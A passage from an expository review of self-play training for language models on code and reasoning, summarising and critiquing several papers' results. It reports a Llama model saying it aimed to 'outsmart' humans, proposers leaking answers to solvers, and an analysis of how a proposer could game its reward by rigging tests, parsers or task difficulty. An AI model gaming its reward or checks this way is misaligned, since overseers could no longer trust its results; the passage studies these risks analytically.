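Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of removing parts of the system when training Qwen2.5-7B. The model scored 39.8 before training and 46.8 after training with the full system. Training on output prediction alone raised the score to 43.3, half of the full gain. The score was 43.8 without the program-writing task, and the same when the proposer could not see earlier tasks. When only the solver role was trained, the model still scored 45.4.

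Rewarding the proposer for suitable difficulty added only 1.4 points of the 7.0-point improvement. However, the untrained proposer shared its weights with the solver, so its tasks could still change as the solver learned. Most of the improvement seems to come from practising on varied programs with correct answers, at least in runs this short.

Several additions failed to help:

- Tasks that asked which error a program would produce made no noticeable difference.
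- To make programs harder over time, the researchers had the proposer build new ones from old ones. It often just returned the old program's result.
- Extra rewards for complex or varied programs made no significant difference.
- Starting from LeetCode problems, which people wrote, raised the early coding scores, but they levelled off at about the same point as before. Mathematics scores were lower.

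Removing comments from the programs made results significantly worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that comments let the proposer pass hints to the solver, which makes some otherwise impossible tasks solvable. Some programs also leaked the answer through variables defined outside the function, and removing those variables also lowered performance. The measured difficulty of a task can therefore depend partly on how much help the proposer gives the solver.

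While planning a task, the Llama model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and treat it as a reason to keep people overseeing self-play loops. The instructions had asked for a puzzle that would challenge a test subject, so the remark may only be an exaggerated restatement of the assignment.

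### What "zero data" means

The "zero data" in Absolute Zero's title refers to training without any human-made tasks or answers. The system still uses a good deal of human work in other forms.

Most of the ability is already in the base model, which learned from human-made code and text. The same training recipe improved Llama-3.1-8B by 3.2 points and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by 10.2, which suggests how much this earlier learning matters.

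The proposer's instructions also call for "deep algorithmic reasoning" and programs that track changing values over several steps, and they suggest using trees, heaps, graphs, recursion, dynamic programming and backtracking. Without this guidance, a model might well choose easier or less useful tasks.

People designed Python and its libraries around problems they cared about. The choice of tasks is another human contribution. Zhao and colleagues decided that predicting outputs, finding inputs and writing programs would be good practice, and their tests show that this choice affected the result.

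Finally, the researchers chose the best checkpoint, a saved version of the model, partly by its scores on the benchmarks they reported. This doesn't train the weights, but it does use outside, human-made problems to decide when to stop training, and it makes the final scores somewhat too high.

### When the model writes its own tests

It is easier to check a prediction of what a given program returns than a program written from a request in ordinary language, because somebody has to supply tests for the written program. In *Learning to Solve and Verify*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write both the code and the tests in a system called Sol-Ver.

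The model wrote about 103,000 problem descriptions, drawing on snippets of open-source code and using human-made benchmark problems as templates. For each problem it wrote several solutions and a set of test inputs, then set the expected outputs by majority vote. If at least one solution passed every test, the system treated that solution and the tests as correct. The model then trained to imitate them and to prefer them to the rejected solutions and outputs.

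| Result, in per cent | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code correct, MBPP | 38.6 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 41.0 |
| Code correct, LiveCodeBench | 18.2 | 26.0 | 26.4 | 27.2 |
| Test outputs correct, MBPP | 42.7 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 51.8 |
| Test outputs correct, LiveCodeBench | 20.1 | 37.1 | 40.7 | 41.5 |

Most of the gain came in the first round. The reported 17.49% improvement in test writing is the average reduction in false positives, which are wrong programs that pass the model's tests. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, the false-positive rate fell only from 20.8% to 18.6%.

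Although Sol-Ver runs code, its reward is less grounded than Absolute Zero's. Execution shows whether a program agrees with a test, but the model itself predicts the test's expected output. If it misinterprets a problem the same way when writing the program and the test, the wrong program passes the wrong test and both enter training. In one trial, Lin and colleagues also accepted solutions that passed only some of the tests. This doubled the amount of data but lowered the MBPP score to 36.0, below its starting value.

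Formal verification avoids the problem of guessed outputs because software proves that a program meets a written specification. In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) built a self-play loop on such proofs and improved pass@1 by up to 9.6 times over their baselines. They found that both the proofs and a proposer that accounts for difficulty were essential. However, a large ratio can come from a low starting score, and a higher pass@1 may reflect greater reliability rather than new ability.

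### More reliable or more able?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to separate new ability from more reliable use of existing ability by giving models up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning on human-made problems. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models typically overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

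The researchers also compared which problems each model solved. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of coding problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved. For two AIME problems, the researchers also found that the base model already assigned high probability to the trained model's answers.

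Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes good answers more frequent without teaching new ways of reasoning. They explain that a model mostly tries approaches that pretraining made likely, and that most attempts that depart from these fail and earn no reward. Training on a stronger model's worked answers, by contrast, raised the score at every number of attempts, which they attribute to new patterns learned from the stronger model.

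Their more detailed results are less uniform than this conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After 150 training steps, the model's score at 256 attempts was almost as high as the base model's. Three of the five other algorithms tested ended slightly above the base model on the same measure, and all six algorithms did so on an easier test. The clear loss came later, when scores on the training problems were still rising quickly but scores on the test problems had almost stopped rising. This looks more like the effect of training too long on a fixed set of problems than a limit on all reinforcement learning.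 Using more attempts per problem during training also helped preserve the score at 128 attempts, though the base model still scored higher.

### What a pass@k curve can prove

If the base model overtakes the trained one at 256 attempts, training has narrowed the range of problems the model can solve with that many attempts. Someone with a good verifier and a large budget might therefore do better with the base model. This doesn't show that training can never widen the range.

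Failure is also weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. If its chance of success on each attempt is one in a thousand, it will fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time. No finite number of attempts can show that the chance is zero. The chance is almost never zero for a language model, because the model gives every possible token some probability, and even random typing would produce a correct proof with enough attempts.

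Correct answers can also be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of solving a given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare correct answers. Among the hardest AIME problems that the base model solved, they found valid reasoning in five of the six clear cases. They also removed problems that the model could guess and saw a similar pattern on the remaining 18. A program is less likely to pass by luck than a numerical answer if the tests are thorough.

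Whether an improvement counts as better reliability or a new ability depends on how long the task is. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 60% of the time. Under a pass@1,024 test, this would count as better reliability, because the base model can usually solve the problem too. If the problem takes thirty steps, the same training raises the success rate on the whole problem from about one in a billion to 21%. No practical test would include enough attempts for the base model to be likely to succeed, so the same improvement would count as a new ability.

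In practice, whether the base model assigns some probability to a solution matters less than whether it would find that solution in a feasible number of attempts. Pass@k curves show this for the problems and numbers of attempts that the researchers tested. Most of the benchmarks here have fairly short solutions, which makes it easier for a base model to match a trained one when given more attempts.

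### The same test for self-play

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, applied this test to Absolute Zero, using Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Self-play raised the score with few attempts. The base models scored higher with many attempts, but that difference was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues suggest that self-play preserves the base model's range better than ordinary reinforcement learning because it keeps producing varied tasks. This is plausible, given that Yue and colleagues' model declined when trained on a fixed set of problems, but it is not well established, since benchmarks of 30 or 164 problems can easily miss a small loss.

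They also looked at what changed inside the models:

- The solver's answers became less varied during training, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Variety fell more slowly when the proposer did not train, probably because the shared weights then received fewer updates.
- In the 7-billion-parameter model, 45.7% of the weights were exactly the same after self-play as before. Ordinary reinforcement learning left more of them unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers, left fewer. Chae and colleagues compared published models that also differed in their data and settings, so the kind of training may not be the only cause.
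- The proposer's questions became harder. Both the trained solver and the base model had lower solve rates on questions from later in training, and the trained solver wrote longer answers to them.

Chae and colleagues then changed the proposer's reward to favour tasks that the solver gets right half the time:

reward = 1 − 2|*s* − 0.5|, or 0 if *s* is 0 or 1

A task with a solve rate of 1/8 now earned 0.25 instead of 0.875, and one with a solve rate of 1/2 earned 1 instead of 0.5. The change favors tasks at the solve rate where group-relative updates are largest, but final accuracy fell by 2%. A drop that small could be chance, but the expected benefit did not appear. This result fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that most of the gain remained even when the proposer earned no reward.

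Chae and colleagues conclude that the base model still limits what self-play can achieve. Besides the curves, they give a proof, adapted from work by Fang Wu and others on ordinary reinforcement learning. It treats each update as a reweighting of the answers:

new probability = old probability × weight / total

An answer with zero probability stays at zero in every round, however large its weight is. Self-play only changes which tasks the model practises on.

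The proof is correct, but it has little bearing on real models, because their probabilities are not zero. Chae and colleagues add a version for answers that are very unlikely. This version limits how much the total probability of such answers can grow in one step, but growth can accumulate. If the limit were 10% per step, a solution with a chance of one in a million could reach more than 1% after 100 steps. Transfer from easier tasks can also make a solution likelier before the model has ever found it. Experiments are needed to test whether a good proposer can bring this about. Chae and colleagues studied one system at two sizes, and they note that other systems or larger models may behave differently.

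### Aiming at problems the model can't solve

Several researchers have argued that the right sequence of tasks can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes this position in its title. Chae and colleagues also point to a system that rewrites existing problems, for which Xiao Liang and others report gains, including at large numbers of attempts. In theorem proving, Bailey and colleagues' self-play solved some targets that their baseline never solved.

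Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026), in *GASP*, tested the idea in Absolute Zero's setting, with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as the base model. To find problems that existing methods could not solve, they started with 601 human-made contest problems and kept only those that the base model, every saved checkpoint of three reinforcement learning runs and the published Absolute Zero model had each failed 100 times. They then trained on the remaining problems and removed any that became solvable, which left 146.

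GASP shows the proposer one of these problems and prompts it for an easier version, which GASP keeps if the solver succeeds on 30% to 70% of attempts. The proposer then makes that version harder, without seeing the original problem, until the solver succeeds on 10% to 50%. One original problem was to find how far a man in iron armour could move around a grid with magnets in it. The easier version was to find the largest connected open area in a maze, and the harder one added diagonal connections. GASP rejects new tasks that are too similar to earlier ones.

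The table gives results on 216 later LiveCodeBench problems, averaged over three runs except for the base model and Absolute Zero:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@20 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 13.6 | 29.7 |
| Absolute Zero, published model | 17.5 | 31.2 |
| GASP | 18.3 | 33.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on the human-made problems | 18.9 | 33.1 |
| GASP plus the human-made problems | 19.9 | 34.5 |

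At 20 attempts, GASP leads Absolute Zero by 2.5 points, or five to six of the 216 problems. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Absolute Zero, because Jana and colleagues picked the best checkpoint of each GASP run by its score on these same problems. In GASP's favour, its runs lasted only about 50 rounds, against 350 steps for Absolute Zero, and its scores were still rising when they ended. Guided self-play worked about as well as training directly on the human-made problems, and combining the two worked best.

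The 146 hard problems test new ability more directly. Across three runs, GASP solved 11 of them at least once in 100 attempts at some checkpoint. As with Bailey and colleagues' unsolved targets, a few successes could come from the extra attempts alone. But a version of GASP that skipped the easier, intermediate tasks solved only 2 across three runs, so those tasks probably helped.

Problems that GASP solved at one checkpoint often went unsolved at the next, so its chance of solving any one of them was probably still around one in a hundred or lower. Solutions were more likely to last when the model also trained on human-made problems, but those included the 146 hard problems.

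## Self-play on real software repositories

Absolute Zero and GASP train on short, standalone programs, but most programming happens in repositories, where many files depend on one another and reflect years of their developers' decisions. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies self-play to these repositories. In its system, Self-play SWE-RL, one 32-billion-parameter model plants bugs in real software and then repairs them.

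Wei and colleagues chose real code because they think an interpreter can't teach what real codebases contain. A person who learned only by interacting with a Python interpreter could master every detail of the language, but the rules of Python don't imply what people have written in it. How a tax program treats a late payment, for example, depends on choices that people made. This is the no-new-information argument applied to programming. Wei and colleagues call their system "a first step toward training superintelligent software agents".

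### One bug from start to finish

The model receives a repository and the software needed to run it. It gets no list of tests, no command for running them and no description of known problems. The proposer and the solver are the same model with different instructions, and both can run commands and edit files.

Suppose the repository manages loans for a public library. One file works out when a book is due and moves the date if the library is closed that day. Another works out fines, up to a maximum. The proposer finds 40 tests that pass, then deletes the code for closed days and the code for the maximum fine. It adjusts what is left so that the program still runs. Six tests now fail. The proposer then deletes four of those six, as if nobody had thought to test for these problems, and submits five files:

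| File | Contents in this example |
|---|---|
| Test script | The command that runs the 40 tests |
| List of test files | The names of the files that contain those tests |
| Test parser | A short program that turns the raw output into a pass or fail for each test |
| Bug patch | The deletions from the due-date and fines files |
| Test-weakening patch | The deletion of the four tests |

The system accepts the bug only if it passes these checks:

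- The listed test files exist in the original repository and include every test file that the weakening patch changes.
- The parser reliably converts the test output into results.
- Enough tests pass on the original code.
- The bug patch changes enough files.
- Enough of the passing tests fail once the bug is in place.
- The weakening patch hides at least some of those failures.
- Every changed file contributes to the bug. The system restores one file at a time and reruns the original tests, and at least one failing test must pass each time.

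Here, restoring the due-date file fixes the failing tests about closed days, and restoring the fines file fixes the failing tests about the maximum, so the bug passes the last check.

The solver starts with the broken code and the weakened tests. The system deletes the repository's history beforehand so that the solver can't look up the original code. Instead of a bug report, the solver gets the text of the four deleted tests and a request to make the code pass them. One test might require that a book due on a Monday when the library is closed becomes due on Tuesday. Wei and colleagues also tried having the model write bug reports in ordinary language, but the reports copied the tests, made little sense and were all alike.

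For each of the solver's eight attempts, the system restores the original test files and runs all 40 tests. The solver's reward is 1 if they all pass and −1 otherwise. If two attempts succeed, the solve rate is 0.25 and the proposer's reward is 0.55.

A failed repair can become a new task. For example, one attempt might move due dates past a closed day but go wrong when the library closes for two days in a row. The system adds this faulty repair to the broken code, and the solver tries again from there. Such higher-order bugs are closer than deleted code to the mistakes programmers make while working. Wei and colleagues go only one step beyond the original bug, because more steps would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

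Restoring the test files stops the solver from cheating by editing them. But the solver can still read the tests used to grade its work, so it could write code that works only for the exact dates in them. Wei and colleagues did not see this happen, and they suggest keeping some tests hidden in future.

### The gains and how to read them

The base model was a version of Meta's Code World Model saved before its reinforcement learning stage. After 150 steps of self-play, its score had risen by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 harder ones. Wei and colleagues put the standard error of such comparisons on SWE-bench Verified at about 2 points, so the gain there is far too large to be evaluation noise. The benchmark issues are written in ordinary language, which the solver had not practised on, so its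 skill carried over to a different kind of request.

For comparison, Wei and colleagues trained the same base model on issues that people had written or curated, with the matching tests. This baseline used the same repositories and training settings. The self-play model scored higher on both benchmarks throughout training. Wei and colleagues conclude that tasks the model creates itself give a richer learning signal than human-made ones.

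That conclusion is broader than the comparison supports. The two runs differ in more than who made the tasks, since a proposer can make many different bugs from one repository, while the baseline has only the issues people prepared for it. The steady lead is also weaker evidence than it looks, because chance effects in a run can carry over from one checkpoint to the next. This baseline is also only one way of using human data. *SWE-Master (2026)*, which combined supervised training with reinforcement learning on a different 32-billion-parameter model, reached 61.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Supervised training alone brought that model to 57.8%.

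Both benchmarks have since lost some credibility. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that SWE-bench Verified, which the company published in 2024, is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have seen its problems or solutions in training. OpenAI also audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, which amounts to at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later estimated that about 30% of the tasks there are broken too. *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to the benchmark by the research group Epoch AI, now carries the label "Flawed".

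These problems matter most when comparing the strongest models, whose scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. They matter less when comparing one model before and after training, because faulty tests lower both scores and any solutions the base model had memorised were available to it both times. Training might still help a model recall a memorised solution more reliably, so contamination could account for part of a gain. A difference of a point or two between methods means little on either benchmark.

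### What the ablations say about difficulty

Wei and colleagues also trained several altered versions of the system and averaged each one's score over all 1,231 benchmark tasks. Training the model only to plant bugs made it worse at fixing them. Training it only to repair a fixed pool of bugs from earlier self-play runs worked less well than full self-play. They take this to mean that the supply of bugs has to keep evolving. They also argue that the model learns from planting bugs because it must work out what the tests cover. The decline after training only on planting counts against that argument, unless planting helps only when combined with repair.

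The proposer's instructions also affected how much the solver learned. When the instructions only asked for bugs, the model mostly made one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned least. Telling the model to remove large pieces of code worked better. The best version switched at random between removing code and undoing past changes from the repository's history, which can bring back bugs that programmers had already fixed.

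Wei and colleagues compared the proposer's reward, which depends on how often the solver succeeds, with a simpler one that gives 1 for a bug that passes the checks and −1 for one that fails them. The original reward had only a slight, largely negligible advantage. They suspect that a single noisy number contains too little information for the proposer to learn what makes a bug suitable.

The arithmetic supports the claim that the reward is noisy. Under the original formula, the proposer earns an average reward of 0.37 for a bug that the solver fixes 25% of the time, and 0.09 for one that it fixes half the time. But with only eight attempts, the reward for the harder bug has a standard deviation of 0.45, which is larger than the difference between the two averages. The proposer would need many similar bugs to learn which difficulty gives a higher average reward.

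This result is evidence against the idea that rewarding the proposer for difficulty causes the gains. In the Absolute Zero experiments, too, most of the improvement remained when the proposer earned no reward. Difficulty still affects the solver's updates, and the tasks may still adapt because the proposer shares its weights with the solver, as in Absolute Zero.

*Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compared several proposer rewards in a similar system built on Qwen3.5-9B. After three rounds, the system scored 47.4% on SWE-bench Verified with Absolute Zero's formula, and 48.2% and 48.8% with two formulas that favour medium difficulty, a difference of at most seven problems out of 500.

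A reward for usefulness did somewhat better, at 50.4%. It compares the direction a new bug would move the solver's weights with the direction 100 trusted tasks would move them. Unlike the similar reward in Cowsik and colleagues' experiment, it uses outside tasks to set the direction, which gives the proposer guidance about what is worth learning that solve rates can't provide. Xiao and colleagues observed that a reward for moderate difficulty often selected bugs in obscure parts of a library, which the solver sometimes fixed by luck without learning anything it could reuse.

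### How the proposer could win

In an appendix, Wei and colleagues work out how a very capable proposer would maximize its reward. The reward peaks when the solver succeeds about a quarter of the time, so the ideal strategy is to keep the solver at that rate forever.

If the proposer could write the final tests, it could add one that passes at random 25% of the time. A rule against random tests wouldn't prevent this, because the proposer could write a test that computes a number from the text of the solver's code and passes for a quarter of the possible values. The same code would always get the same verdict, but different repairs would still pass or fail by luck. The proposer could also add an exception so that the original code always passes.

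Self-play SWE-RL restores the original test files, which blocks the simplest version of this trick, putting a random failure in the tests. The proposer could still put the failure in the program and scramble the codebase so thoroughly that the solver can't find it. The proposer also writes the script that runs the tests and the parser that reads the results, so in principle it could hide the trick in either of those.

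The proposer can also control difficulty without a trick, by settling on one narrow kind of task and adjusting a single setting. Suppose it combines several independent bugs of one type, and the solver has to fix them all. If the solver fixes each bug with a probability of 70%, the solve rate for four bugs is 24%. If practice raises that probability to 90%, the proposer can use thirteen bugs to bring the solve rate back to 25%. The solver has improved, but only at one kind of bug, and the proposer has no reason to try anything else.

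Wei and colleagues don't report that their proposer did any of this. They advise grounding it in a large and varied collection of real code and keeping it from moving far from its initial instructions. They explicitly don't want self-play to run long enough for the proposer to find its best strategy. A simple way to follow this advice is to use a reward that ignores the solve rate, which removes the incentive to hold the solver back and, in the ablation, barely lowered performance.

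### When the bugs stop looking real

A proposer can also drift without any such strategy. Tests show whether an edit broke the program, but not whether a programmer would make that mistake. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) studied this drift on single Python functions in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, using Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct as both proposer and solver. Their proposer could edit a correct function in any way, as long as the result ran and failed at least one test.

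The solver was tested on 127 programming tasks, each with four versions: a bug a person introduced, a faulty AI solution a person edited, an unedited error by a weaker AI model, and an unedited error by a stronger one. With plain self-play, the solver improved at first on these bugs and then got worse, mainly on those that people had written or edited.

Anchored self-play counters this with 900 reference bugs from the same four sources. The solver sometimes practises on a reference bug in place of a generated one. The proposer gets a bonus for realism:

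reward = difficulty reward + 0.2 × (similarity to reference bugs − recent average similarity)

To measure similarity, a separate model converts each edit into a list of numbers, such that similar edits get similar lists. The system then compares the new edit with the five closest reference edits. The table shows the percentage of bugs that each version fixed:

| Version | Human-written | Human-edited | Weaker AI | Stronger AI | Average |
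|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.3 | 30.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 25.8 |
| Frozen proposer, with reference bugs | 58.3 | 30.7 | 10.2 | 12.6 | 27.9 |
| Plain self-play | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 29.1 |
| Anchored self-play | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 36.1 |

In this table, plain self-play beats the base model by 5.4 points on human-written bugs. Choi and colleagues write that self-play degrades on these bugs, but the decline they describe is from a peak earlier in training. In another comparison in the same paper, plain self-play fixed only 31.7% of the human-written bugs, far below the base model, while anchored self-play fixed 64.2%. Choi and colleagues don't explain why plain self-play's two results differ so much. They used separate validation tasks to choose the checkpoints for their main results, so the low score may come from a later checkpoint, after a collapse. Giving the proposer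 and solver separate weights did not prevent the drop.

With reference bugs in the solver's training but no bonus for realism, self-play averaged 29.5%, compared with 27.9% when the proposer was frozen, a difference of about 8 of the 508 test bugs. Adding the realism bonus raised the average by another 6.6 points, so the proposer's objective mattered more in this experiment than whether it adapted at all.

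Part of anchored self-play's lead comes from practising on the kinds of bug that appear in the test. On DebugBench, an outside collection, its lead over plain self-play shrank from 7.0 points to 1.6 (60.3% against 58.7%). When Choi and colleagues trained the model on other DebugBench bugs, anchored self-play reached 66.3%. The references therefore seem to prepare the solver for particular kinds of bug more than they improve repair in general.

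Both forms of self-play had a larger lead over the base model with ten attempts than with one. The lead grew from 10.3 to 13.4 points for anchored self-play and from 3.3 to 4.5 points for plain self-play. In Yue and colleagues' experiments with reinforcement learning, by contrast, allowing more attempts often erased the gains. Ten attempts are too few to rule out the base model overtaking the self-play models with more.

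### Reruns on other models

Xiao and colleagues reran Self-play SWE-RL as a baseline, with 12,000 accepted tasks per round. Their own method, Socratic-SWE, also has a model summarise the solver's past attempts as a list of weaknesses and useful habits, which the proposer uses to choose bugs. The table shows scores on SWE-bench Verified, in per cent:

| Method | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
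|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play SWE-RL | 42.6 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 47.0 | 47.8 | 48.0 |
| Socratic-SWE | 42.6 | 46.2 | 48.4 | 50.4 | 51.6 | 52.0 |

The rerun supports the claim that planting and repairing bugs can improve a model, though the gain was 5.4 points rather than 10.4. Both methods had nearly levelled off by the fifth round. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the fixed set of repositories, which offers fewer new weaknesses to target as training goes on. They didn't test whether adding repositories would restart progress.

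Xiao and colleagues also adapted R-Zero to software repair, using majority votes as the reward. Its score rose to 43.2% in the first round and fell to 41.8% by the third, slightly below the base model. The drop is only four problems, but the contrast with the versions that ran real tests fits the earlier evidence on rewards from voting.

A much smaller rerun in *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found less improvement. It started from 101 resolved issues and used Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct. Self-play SWE-RL raised the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro only from 27.7% to 29.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points between evaluations. In a preliminary study with four attempts per bug, the solver failed every attempt on 47 of 63 bugs and succeeded on every attempt on 3. Only the other 13, with mixed results, could provide a training signal for group-relative updates.

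Liang and colleagues responded by adding a stronger model as a teacher. It solved 17 of the 47 hardest bugs at least once in four attempts, which gave the solver worked examples to learn from. With the teacher and a task filter that tracks the gap between teacher and solver, the score reached 31.7%. However, these experiments are tiny, with one round of reinforcement learning using nine tasks. The significance test also compared repeated evaluations of single trained models, so it doesn't account for differences between training runs. We can therefore infer little from the weak result for Self-play SWE-RL about training on the scale that Wei and colleagues used, with 512 processors and about 2.5 billion tokens.

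Liang and colleagues ran a more informative test, in which they enlarged the starting set and trained until progress stopped on separate development tasks. With 101, 400 and 1,000 source issues, the best scores on SWE-Bench Pro were 32.0%, 32.6% and 33.3%. This partly supports the idea that the supply of real code limits the loop, but using about ten times as many issues raised the score by only 1.3 points. On TerminalBench, which tests other command-line work, the largest set gave the lowest of the three scores.

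### What real code contributes

None of these experiments directly tests the argument about the interpreter. A direct test would compare two otherwise similar runs, one on real repositories and one on code the model invented. The best indirect evidence is that the proposer did better when it could draw on a repository's history, which contains real mistakes and their repairs. Wei and colleagues also tried training on only 23 repository snapshots from the benchmarks, all older than the test issues. This did no better than training on a larger number of unrelated repositories, which suggests that training on a variety of repositories helps at least as much as training on the ones used in the test.

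The base model was presumably trained on a lot of public code before self-play, so some of the repositories' contents were not new to it. Reinforcement learning also teaches the rest only indirectly, because it doesn't train the model to reproduce the files it reads. Much of the benefit may come from practice at searching, editing and testing, which real repositories allow even if they contain nothing new to the model.

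Besides the code, people also wrote the tests that define a correct repair and recorded the history that produced the best bugs. Self-play SWE-RL saves people a lot of work by removing the need for them to turn a repository into training tasks, but it still depends on software that someone has already built and tested. Wei and colleagues hope for agents that can create new software from scratch, though their experiments only test repairs to existing programs.

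Wei and colleagues also used only one base model and ended every run after 150 steps. They report that they could not scale up further because training became unstable and the model began to produce gibberish. They list poor settings, the length of the tasks, the base model and self-play itself as possible causes. Scores were still improving within the reported runs, so the results don't show whether progress would have continued or reached a plateau.

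Wei and colleagues compare their approach to AlphaZero, but they explain in an appendix why the comparison fails. More self-play brings a chess program closer to perfect play, but it could push their proposer toward a strategy that teaches the solver nothing.

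## Rewards from agents judging one another

A software test can check whether a bug fix works without relying on anyone's judgment. Where no such test exists, a training loop can instead use interaction rewards, which come from agents judging one another. A second agent may notice a mistake that the first would repeat, but it may also miss the mistake or learn to raise objections that sound stronger than they are.

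### How CoMAS rewards a discussion

Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, trained four copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on their own discussions. Each discussion has eight rounds. In every round, the system picks agents at random to write a solution, to criticise it, and to score it in light of the criticism. Later rounds build on the latest solutions and criticisms, but not on the scores. The scores mean:

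- **3:** the solution is correct and the objections fail.
- **2:** the objections are right about minor flaws, but the solution is still mostly correct.
- **1:** the critic has found a fatal mistake.

If the score is *τ*, then

solver's reward = (*τ* − 1)/2, critic's reward = (3 − *τ*)/2

The solver's and critic's rewards always add up to 1, so one gains what the other loses. The scale has no score for a wrong solution whose mistake the critic misses. The critic also gets nothing for approving a correct solution, so it earns reward only by getting the scorer to accept an objection.

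The scorer gets a reward of 0 for a readable score, whether or not the score is right, and −1 for an unreadable one. This is meant to keep the scorer neutral, but the update subtracts the average reward over everything an agent wrote. Solutions and criticisms together average 0.5, and a third of the outputs are scores, so the overall average is about 0.33. As Xue and colleagues write the formula, the reward for a readable score is therefore always below average, and training makes the agent a little less likely to repeat whatever score it gave.

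CoMAS has no proposer. Its agents serve as one another's partners, but the questions come from existing datasets: 600 in mathematics, 600 in coding and 800 in science. Training doesn't use the reference answers. The method includes a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, but Xue and colleagues set the penalty's weight to zero in these runs.

In one discussion, the agents have to find the length of a copper wire that weighs 22 grams and is 0.25 mm thick. The answer is about 5,002 cm.

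| Solver's answer | Error | Score | Solver's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.14 cm | Radius ten times too large | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5,000 cm | Only a slip in an intermediate figure | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4,840 cm | Cross-section about 3% too large | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first score was right, although the scorer wrongly blamed the value of π. In the last round, the critic gave the correct cross-section but concluded that the wire was 2.38 cm long. The scorer dismissed the whole criticism, and the less accurate solution earned twice as much as the correct one.

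*Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning*, an ICML paper, proposes rewarding a critique for helping other agents improve their solutions. The first critic in the wire discussion would score well under that rule, because it pointed out the right radius and the next solver used it. But the system still needs a way to check that the new solution is better.

### Gains alone and in a group

The largest gain in Xue and colleagues' main results is 19.8 percentage points. It comes from GSM8K, the set of school word problems, when the agents worked in AutoGen, a framework in which several agents solve a task through conversation. The table compares this setup with a single agent answering alone:

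| Benchmark | Alone, untrained | Alone, trained | AutoGen, untrained | AutoGen, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.0 | 85.4 | 52.6 | 72.4 |
| MATH-500 | 51.4 | 52.8 | 38.4 | 45.8 |
| HumanEval | 68.9 | 70.7 | 39.6 | 50.6 |
| MBPP | 54.0 | 56.2 | 29.8 | 38.0 |
| SciBench | 32.7 | 34.7 | 20.2 | 22.9 |
| GPQA | 26.8 | 27.5 | 16.3 | 23.0 |
| MMLU | 61.4 | 62.4 | 37.4 | 50.6 |

The untrained model scored much lower on every benchmark in AutoGen than it did working alone. Even after training, the agents in AutoGen scored lower than one untrained agent working alone. The 19.8-point gain therefore mostly reflects how badly a small model handled this kind of conversation before training.

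The single-agent gains range from 0.67 to 2.20 points and average 1.5. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gain is three more problems solved. The average gain is 2.0 points when the system takes a majority vote over several answers, and 1.8 when agents debate before answering.

Results with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct support this reading of the AutoGen figure. Before training, the model scored 87.4 on GSM8K in AutoGen and 88.4 alone, so training had little lost accuracy to recover and added only 2.6 points in AutoGen. Across all seven benchmarks, the average gain in AutoGen was 9.8 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one. The larger model still gained an average of 1.5 points as a single agent.

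Xue and colleagues repeated the single-agent evaluation of the smaller model with five random seeds and found an average gain of 2.0 points. Most of the differences were well outside the variation between evaluations, which shows that this particular trained model was slightly better than the untrained one. They ran the training only once for this comparison, so the results don't measure how much the gain would vary between training runs.

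### The number of agents

Adding agents seemed to help. The table shows average gains over the untrained model on the same seven benchmarks:

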